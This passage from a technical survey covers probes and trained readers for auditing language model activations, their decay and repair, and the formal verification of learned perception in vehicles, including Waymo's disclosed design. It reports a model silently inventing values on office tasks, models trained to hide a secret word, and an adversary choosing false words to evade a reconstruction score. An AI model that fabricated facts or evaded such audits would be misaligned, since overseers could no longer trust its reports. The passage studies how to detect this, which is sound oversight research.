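Here θ are the model's parameters and φ are the linear predictors' parameters. L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text, h(θ) is the activation, y is the correct content, and L_φ is the predictors' loss, weighted by w. A joint concept bottleneck uses a similar sum, but RECAP does not force all information through the chosen content. It makes some of the code readable and leaves the rest as it was.

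The linear predictors train with the model, so the two could develop a private convention. Dingeto therefore measured readability only with new probes fitted after training. In the story models, these probes recovered the chosen content perfectly, while the text loss rose by 0.001 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 0.1 per cent. New readers trained on these models described the chosen content almost perfectly, under both their own rebuilder and an independent one. None of the five runs produced a private code.

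The second test used Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a passage that contains the word than to one that does not:

| Words chosen | Increase in text loss | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.77–0.80 |
| 64 | 0.010 nats | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | 0.14–0.20 nats | 0.97–0.99 |

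With 64 words, any harm to token prediction is too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the typical probability of the correct token fell by 13 to 18 per cent, a large drop. Dingeto also gave the second loss ten times as much weight in the 512-word run, so the number of words may not be the only reason. A first attempt with 512 words failed because each word was rare, and the predictors reached a low loss by always predicting "absent". Only the new probes showed that the content had not become readable. Giving more weight to the rare positive cases solved this.

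New descriptions improved much less than the probes. For models trained with RECAP, 44 to 46 per cent of the words that the descriptions attributed to the recent text did occur there, compared with 0 to 6 per cent for ordinary models. A probe that found the same share of the words present was right about 80 per cent of the time. A larger reader and a direct reward for truth did not close this gap. The rebuilder still relied on false words, though somewhat less than before.

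Overseers may find the probes more useful for checking the descriptions. On the model trained with RECAP, a new probe flagged 93 per cent of the false claims about words the developer had chosen in advance, and 87 per cent of its flags were correct. Dingeto also simulated an adversary who replaces a true word with the false word that least reduces the reconstruction score. This avoided about 87 per cent of the penalty for a random false word. The probe still separated true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51, about chance. RECAP gave no advantage for words the developer had not chosen.

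RECAP lets people check claims about what content a model stores, but it does not show that the model uses that content. When Dingeto overwrote the chosen content in the activation, the model's behaviour barely changed. The method also requires access to training, so a finished model would have to be trained further. A developer could in principle add a similar predictor to a vision encoder to keep the colour of a traffic light readable while the encoder and language model train together, but these experiments did not test this.

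A single author did all of this work using very small models, and many of the results come from one run each. The penalty could be quite different in a model thousands of times larger.

### When a model outgrows its probes

A probe may stop working if its model is trained further, even if the model still holds the same information. Dingeto fitted probes to the story models, then kept training the models without updating the probes. Within 1,500 steps, the probes performed almost at chance.

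Like an encoder and its decoder, a model's layers can change their code together without changing the answers, and the old probe then looks in the wrong place. This suggests a repair. The auditor runs the same inputs through the old and the new model, and finds the matrix A and vector b that minimise

Σ ‖A h_new + b − h_old‖².

The auditor fits an affine map from the new activations to the old ones, which multiplies each new activation h_new by a matrix A and adds a constant vector b. The auditor then applies the old probe to A h_new + b. Fitting the map requires no labels, because the training examples are pairs of new and old versions of the same activation.

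With about 7,000 pairs of activations, such a map restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases that Dingeto tried. Six of these involved models trained from different random starts. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance, so the representation had also stretched or sheared in some directions. Dingeto reports that Duan independently found that probes decayed and could be repaired in the same way in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

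A map can repair a linear probe only if the content is still linearly readable. When Dingeto removed the RECAP predictors and continued to train Pythia on text alone, most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps, even for newly fitted probes, so no map could have restored it for a linear probe. Applying the extra loss at every tenth step preserved much of the gain, so a developer would have to keep applying it during later training, though less often.

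### Tests modelled on audits

Dingeto and Denamganaï tested claims about the text, but auditors usually want to know about the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing built tests for Qwen3-8B that are closer to what auditors need. They asked about an author's age, native language or historical period, and also tested whether descriptions reveal that a hint misled the model or that the model invented a fact.

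In the hint test, Qwen3-8B was given 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. The hint counted as misleading Qwen if it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the square, and not if it gave the same wrong answer both times. A judge then used a description of the activation at the last square to try to tell the two cases apart. The text does not state the correct verdict, because that depends on how Qwen would have answered a different prompt.

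The invention test used office tasks that Qwen could not complete because necessary information was missing. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases in which Qwen reliably made up a value without saying so. Some descriptions revealed this with phrases such as "mock license records". The judge wrongly detected an invention in only about 1 per cent of honest cases, but the results varied too much between training runs to compare readers.

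Bazzani and Mossing also gave the writer more activations to read. The original method reads one layer, but in six models trained to keep a secret word, earlier layers revealed the word more reliably. Their version reads 28 layers at once, along with a weighted summary of activations from earlier positions. Its training also ends with the 50 steps that reward accurate claims. It beat the original on most of their tests.

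To calculate the late reward, a judge model compares each description with the preceding text and four possible continuations, then scores the description from 1 to 9. The judge cannot check claims about the model's inner state, so they don't affect the score. The reward therefore improves the claims that a person could have verified anyway. It remains unknown whether claims about reasoning become more accurate as a side effect.

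Longer training made descriptions less informative about mathematics problems and the periods of books, but it continued to help on some other tests. Descriptions became better at revealing secret words and artificially inserted concepts for most of the 500 steps, so a developer who stopped training when reconstruction stopped improving would end up with a worse tool for some audits. Scores on the hint test stayed flat after the first 100 steps, and none of the improvements to the reader raised them.

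The scores may be flat because activations contain little information about what the model would have done with another prompt. Bazzani and Mossing cite a related result by Karvonen and colleagues, who tested whether such tools help predict if an edit to the prompt will change the model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone. An overseer who can run the model can answer this kind of question more directly by removing the hint and checking whether the answer changes, which is how Bazzani and Mossing labelled their own examples.

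## Verifying learned perception in vehicles and control systems

Probes, swaps and trained readers all test a code on examples, so the system may still behave differently on an input nobody tried. Formal verification proves that the output has a stated property for every input in a stated set, for example that a car's brakes engage. The proof covers the encoder and decoder together, so nobody needs to read the code between them.

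### Propagating bounds through a network

Suppose an encoder takes two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, and outputs the code z = x₁ − x₂. The decoder brakes the car whenever z exceeds 0.2. If x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6, the smallest possible z is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the largest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. Calculating these limits from the ranges of the inputs is called bound propagation. Since even the smallest z exceeds 0.2, the car brakes for every pair of readings in these ranges.

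The proof does not show that z measures the distance to an obstacle. It would be just as valid if z were a difference in brightness between two patches of road. The same proof would also work, with the signs reversed, if the encoder sent −z and the decoder braked below −0.2.

In a network with many layers, simple interval arithmetic gives bounds that are too wide because it ignores how quantities depend on each other. If z = x₁ − x₂ and the next layer computes z + x₂, the result is x₁, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Adding the ranges of z and x₂ instead gives 0.7 to 1.3, because the lower bound combines the smallest z with the smallest x₂, although the two never occur together. Interval arithmetic therefore could not prove that the result stays above 0.8, even though it always does.

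Linear relaxation bounds each quantity between two linear formulas in the inputs instead of two fixed numbers. Here it would keep z as x₁ − x₂ and recover the exact range. For a step that isn't linear, it encloses the curve between straight lines. If a lies between −1 and 1, for example, max(0, a) lies between 0 and (a + 1)/2. The gap between the lines loosens the final bounds, so a failed proof may mean that the system is unsafe or that the bounds are too loose.

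### The specification problem

A proof requires a specification, which states the set of inputs and the property that must hold for them. Writing one is the hardest part when the input comes from a camera, because nobody can express "contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. If developers could, they would not need to train a network to detect pedestrians. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) points out that software engineers also rely on specifications for unit tests and modular design, so the lack of one affects more than formal proofs.

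Much of the research on verifying learned perception starts from one image and checks that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel can change by a small amount. This property is precise, but it represents physical changes poorly. A slight change in camera angle could alter every pixel, according to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025). At the edge of a white post on a dark road, a shift of one pixel can turn a black pixel white. A bound that allowed every pixel to change that much would admit every possible image, including one without the post.

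The alternative is to state the property in physical terms, such as a distance that must stay above zero, and to analyse the whole control loop:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, C(P(sₜ))).

Here sₜ is the physical state at step t, P is the camera that turns the state into an image, C is the controller that turns the image into an action, and f is the physics that produces the next state. Engineers can often write down f, and C is a known network. P is the difficult part, because verification requires determining which images a given set of states can produce.

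### Moving the objects in a known scene

Estornell and colleagues construct P from cut-out pictures of the objects in a scene. In Acrobot, a simulated pendulum with two linked arms, each arm is a separate layer with a mask that marks its pixels. The state determines how far each picture turns, and the second arm's picture also moves with the end of the first arm.

The method starts from a range of states, such as a first arm at 45 to 50 degrees. DeepG, an existing program, computes lower and upper bounds for every pixel of each layer, as linear formulas in the quantities that move that layer. The method stacks the layers into one picture, propagates the pixel bounds through the controller to get a range of actions, and uses the physics to get a range of next states. Repeating this gives ranges for later steps.

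The final range contains every state the modelled system can reach, and possibly some it can't. If it includes no unsafe state, the modelled system is safe. Estornell and colleagues obtained useful ranges several steps ahead for simulations of Acrobot, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. These ranges widened with each step, most of all for Acrobot's second arm. Computing the bounds took 4 to 26 seconds per step for the largest images, which were 100 × 100 pixels in colour. Earlier methods could not produce useful ranges for Acrobot or the cart even one step ahead.

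This guarantee assumes known physics and a scene that separates into known objects, each with a known way of moving. These assumptions are realistic in a simulator, but on a real street there is no complete list of every object that might appear. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that real-world use would require further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

### Replacing the camera with a learned model

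When nobody can write down how a scene produces an image, a network can learn it from examples. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to turn a physical state, such as distance and speed, into a camera image. They then verified the control loop with this decoder in place of the camera.

Earlier researchers had used image generators that also take random numbers as input, to make the pictures more varied. A verifier has to allow for every value of those numbers, so it considers far more images than the camera could produce. Geng and colleagues left the random numbers out. Their loss is

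L = L_rec(I, Î) + λ‖C(Î) − C(I)‖²,

where I is the original image and Î is the generated one. L_rec penalises differences between the two, with more weight on pixels that affect the controller. The second term penalises differences in the controller's action.

Raising λ to 100 made the generated images 2.8 to 10.8 times less accurate than with λ = 0, but the controller still behaved almost as it did with the original images. The generated images had become partly specific to that controller, and another controller might respond to them incorrectly. Geng and colleagues therefore used λ = 0.1.

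They tested four tasks, including one in the driving simulator CARLA where a car brakes behind a stationary vehicle. The car must not hit the vehicle or stop too far behind it. The verifier computes a range for the safety margin, and a negative margin means the system breaks the rule. The table shows the average width of this range for small sets of starting states, and how far the paths with the new learned camera deviated from those with the original images. The last column covers a larger set of starting states, which the program split into ever smaller pieces until it reached a time limit of 400 or 800 seconds.

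| Task | Width of range, camera model with random numbers | Width of range, without them | Deviation from original paths | Starting states left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.963 | 0.014 | 0.80% | 8.18% |
| Car on a hill | 0.322 | 0.173 | 0.07% | 1.01% |
| Pendulum | 1.533 | 0.793 | 0.08% | 4.31% |
| Braking | 1.832 | 0.477 | 4.45% | 55.55% |

Braking, the task closest to a real use, had both the largest deviation and the most undecided states. The program reached a verdict on 44 per cent of braking's starting states, but it proved that some of these would break the rule, so fewer than 44 per cent were proved safe. Image processing caused most of the excess width in every task, about 67 to 78 per cent on average, and the physics caused the rest.

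The proofs apply only to the loop with the learned camera. If a proof showed that the car stops 0.3 metres short of the vehicle ahead, but errors in the generated images could shift the stopping point by 0.5 metres, a collision would still be possible. Geng and colleagues measured such errors on examples but did not prove a limit on them. Their original images came from simulators, so certifying a physical car would also require accounting for the difference between a simulated camera and a real one.

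### Carrying unsafe regions into a code

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, carry out the verification in a learned code. They assume that a person can describe the goal and the obstacles as regions of the original state, and that examples of the system's movements are available. They train an encoder jointly with a decoder and a network that predicts the next code, then proceed as follows:

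1. They sample states inside an obstacle, encode them, draw the smallest convex shape around the results and enlarge it by a calculated margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, this shape contains the code of every state in the obstacle.
2. For the goal, they keep only codes that no reachable state outside it could produce, with the same confidence.
3. They divide the space of codes into cells and work out which cells could follow each one. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that can supply an error bound with each prediction, estimates the movements. Several cells may follow, because states that share a code can move differently.
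4. Standard software determines for each cell whether every possible path avoids the obstacles and reaches the goal.

The encoded obstacles are slightly too large and the encoded goal is slightly too small, which makes the check conservative. If a cell passes, then with confidence 1 − δ, every original state whose code falls in that cell reaches the goal safely. Reed and colleagues set δ to 0.00001.

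The calculation in the first step requires each number in the code to be a convex function of the input, with further restrictions on the encoder to ensure that all states sharing a code form a single connected region. As with SincNet, the guarantee about the code comes from limiting what the encoder can learn. The decoder helps train the encoder but isn't used in the proof, so the proof would hold even if the encoder had learned to represent information in a way that only this decoder could use.

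In the largest test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, guided by 24 distance readings and the direction of the goal. The encoder compressed the 26 numbers describing the robot's state and readings into two. Reed and colleagues verified about 48 per cent of the space of codes. Dividing that space into cells and finding the possible transitions took nearly two hours. Near one obstacle, a safe path and an unsafe one started in the same cell, so the method could not verify that cell.

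The proof also assumes that the system has no random noise, that its movements are smooth enough for the error bounds to hold, and that there is enough data to learn them. The 24 distance readings are also far fewer than the pixels in a camera image. Reed and colleagues built the encoder only for the analysis, and the robot's controller never used it, so the result concerns where the robot goes and does not explain the vectors inside its controller.

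### Perception contracts

A perception contract avoids modelling the camera by stating how wrong the perception system may be. Miao and colleagues define it as a rule M that gives, for each true state x, the set M(x) of acceptable readings. Let h(x, e) be the reading that the perception system produces in state x under environmental conditions e, such as fog. Let R be a set of safe states. The contract has two requirements:

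- Conformance: for every state x in R and all the conditions covered, the reading h(x, e) is in M(x).
- Correctness: for every state x in R, any reading in M(x) leads the controller to an action that keeps the system in R.

Correctness depends only on the controller and the physics, so engineers can often prove it with established methods. Conformance depends on the image network, and researchers usually check it on data. For a car that follows another, the contract might allow an error of up to 3 metres in the measured distance, so nobody has to define a car in terms of pixels.

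Miao and colleagues used the contract in reverse while the car was driving, to infer the possible true states from a reading. If the reading is 20 metres and the error is at most 3 metres, the true distance is between 17 and 23 metres, and the car acts as if it were 17. This works if an action that is safe in the riskiest possible state is also safe in the other possible states. That is plausible for braking, but less so for steering if the car might be near either edge of the lane.

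They tested this in CARLA with two widely used networks, one that detects vehicles and one that detects lanes. They combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers to make 54 scenarios. With perfect perception the car was safe in all 54, but with the networks it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased the average time to finish by only 2.8 per cent.

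In the 12 remaining failures, the true state lay outside the range that the correction assumed, so conformance did not hold. Miao and colleagues had learned this range from about 5,000 pairs of true states and readings, and on test data it contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. If the misses were independent, a run of 20 readings would be free of them only about 16 per cent of the time. In practice misses probably cluster in bad weather, and many do no harm, but the safety proof requires that there be none.

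### Conformal shields

With conformal prediction, a perception system outputs a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The developer chooses an error rate α and sets aside labelled examples for calibration. In a common version, each example's score is 1 minus the probability the network gave the true answer. With 825 examples and α = 0.05, the developer takes the 785th smallest score as the limit. For a new image, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the limit. The set contains the true answer with probability at least 95 per cent if the new image and the calibration examples are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no special order.

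*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combined these sets with a shield, a rule that blocks actions with too high a risk. Its example was an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway, simulated with a small wheeled robot. The network classifies each picture into one of 15 states, each combining one of five sideways positions with one of three headings. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. For example, if the aircraft could be at either edge of the taxiway, the shield may block a turn in either direction.

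Sometimes the shield blocks every action, and the aircraft gets stuck. With sets at the 95 per cent level, this was rare enough that the aircraft completed more runs than with an ordinary shield that used a single answer. At 99 and 99.5 per cent, the sets were larger. The aircraft less often left the taxiway or turned too far, but it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield.

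The 95 per cent guarantee applies to one image, and a guarantee for a complete run is harder to obtain. Scarbro and colleagues prove one only for the case where perception is perfect and the aircraft never gets stuck. If the shield allows only actions with a risk of at most λ, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 0.1, their strictest setting, and 30 steps, this limit is 96 per cent, which is a very weak guarantee, although the actual risk may be much lower.

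With real perception, the shield undermines the statistical assumption because the calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway, while a shielded aircraft reaches some positions more often than others. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration data with the shield in use, recalibrating and repeating. They leave this procedure and a proof for the shielded system to future work.

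### When conditions change

A proof about a perception system depends on its assumptions, so it may no longer apply when it starts to snow. Estornell and colleagues' bounds cover only the objects in the model, not a dog that runs into the scene. A learned camera trained only on data from clean lenses cannot be relied on to produce the right image for a dirty one. Miao and colleagues' contract covers only the environmental factors that experts chose in advance.

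Another weakness of conformal prediction is that its guarantee is an average. Suppose 90 per cent of the calibration images show clear weather and 10 per cent show fog. If the prediction sets contain the true state 98.9 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent of the time in fog, the average is 95 per cent and the guarantee holds. In a week of constant fog, the sets would contain the true state only 60 per cent of the time, even though the system had not changed.

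A developer can widen the stated conditions, but this makes bounds looser and prediction sets larger, which leaves more cases undecided and more vehicles stuck. A monitor could try to detect when conditions have moved outside the stated set, but a monitor that has to recognise unfamiliar scenes from camera images is itself a learned perception system with no complete specification.

### What Waymo has disclosed

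Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines a learned code with explicit descriptions of the scene. All design details here come from the company itself. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes two encoders. One combines camera, lidar and radar data and is built for speed. The other is a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, and is meant for unusual situations such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Both feed a "world decoder" that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car.

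The components of Waymo's driving system exchange learned vectors, and training signals pass back through all of them, so the encoders and decoder train jointly. The system also produces explicit representations of objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. Waymo uses these for simulation, training feedback and safety checks while driving. The cars run smaller models trained to imitate larger ones of the same design.

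A separate onboard validation layer checks each proposed path. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described this layer as an independent, AI-based system that tests paths against physical limits and traffic law. A check on paths is much easier to specify than a check on pixels, because "do not enter the space occupied by an object" is a condition on positions. But the check depends on the objects' positions, which again come from learned perception. Neither post gives a formal proof or an error rate for the layer.

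Waymo also claims a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. If correct, this is strong evidence about how the whole system performs in the conditions where it has driven, but it is not evidence about whether the explicit objects match what the learned vectors contain.

### The case for purer end-to-end systems

Tesla and Wayve, which compete with Waymo, promote a single network that goes from sensor data to driving decisions with as few separate parts as possible. They argue mainly that simple designs tend to win once developers have enough data and computing power, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Wayve also argues that its network adapts more easily to new cities. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, concedes that the company's earlier modular system was much easier to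 debug, but says that human values proved very hard to write as code.

Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. A fixed list of objects and speeds might omit a pedestrian's posture or a driver's glance, just as an incomplete list of bird features omits the beak that distinguishes two birds. Learned vectors can encode such details.

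Waymo's objection to driving with a single network is about safety and how to prove it. Dolgov considers such a network an easy start but far from adequate for full autonomy at scale. Engineers who know which objects are in a scene can test whether the sensor encoder finds them, without involving the rest of the system. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar. As Axios notes, the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with years of testing, and Waymo's experience does not settle the debate.

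Understanding AI concludes that the designs are converging. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system, not how many parts it has, and by that definition Waymo's system is end-to-end. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", although the company has published little about it. Understanding AI expects Wayve to need more separately testable parts as it moves towards commercial service. This inference is reasonable but relies on diagrams and interviews, and companies have marketing reasons to exaggerate their differences.

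### Does the planner rely on the objects?

Even in Waymo's design, a correct list of objects may not explain what the car does. The world decoder also receives learned vectors, which may carry information that the list lacks, like the leakage past named concepts. The Understanding AI article speculates that Waymo uses a method like one the company published in 2024, in which each object has its own learned vector. If so, an object's label would be "pedestrian" while its vector also described the position of the head, arms and legs. In concept embedding models, which have the same structure, the decoder worked from the vectors.

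A swap test could settle the question. Waymo's simulator can generate camera and lidar data from a structured description of a scene, so engineers could make two versions of a crossing that differ only in whether a pedestrian is stepping onto the road. They would run the version with the pedestrian and change the list and the vectors separately:

| Object list | Learned vectors | If the planner relies on the list | If it relies on the vectors |
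|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian removed | Unchanged | Stops braking | Still brakes |
| Unchanged | Taken from the version without the pedestrian | Still brakes | Stops braking |

If the car brakes in both cases, either source is enough by itself, and removing the pedestrian from both should make it drive on. The engineers would need the same control as in the traffic-light test, using vectors from another run that includes the pedestrian. They would also have to switch off the validation layer, or record the planned path before the layer intervenes, because it could stop the car even if the planner had ignored the pedestrian. Waymo doesn't report such a test in either of its posts.

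Whether the planner uses the list matters more for some purposes than for others. A safety check can compare a proposed path with the listed objects even if the planner ignored them, as long as the list is accurate. The check gives less protection when the same encoder produces both the list and the vectors, because a pedestrian the encoder misses could be absent from both. An investigator who uses the list to explain why a car failed to brake needs evidence that the planner used it.
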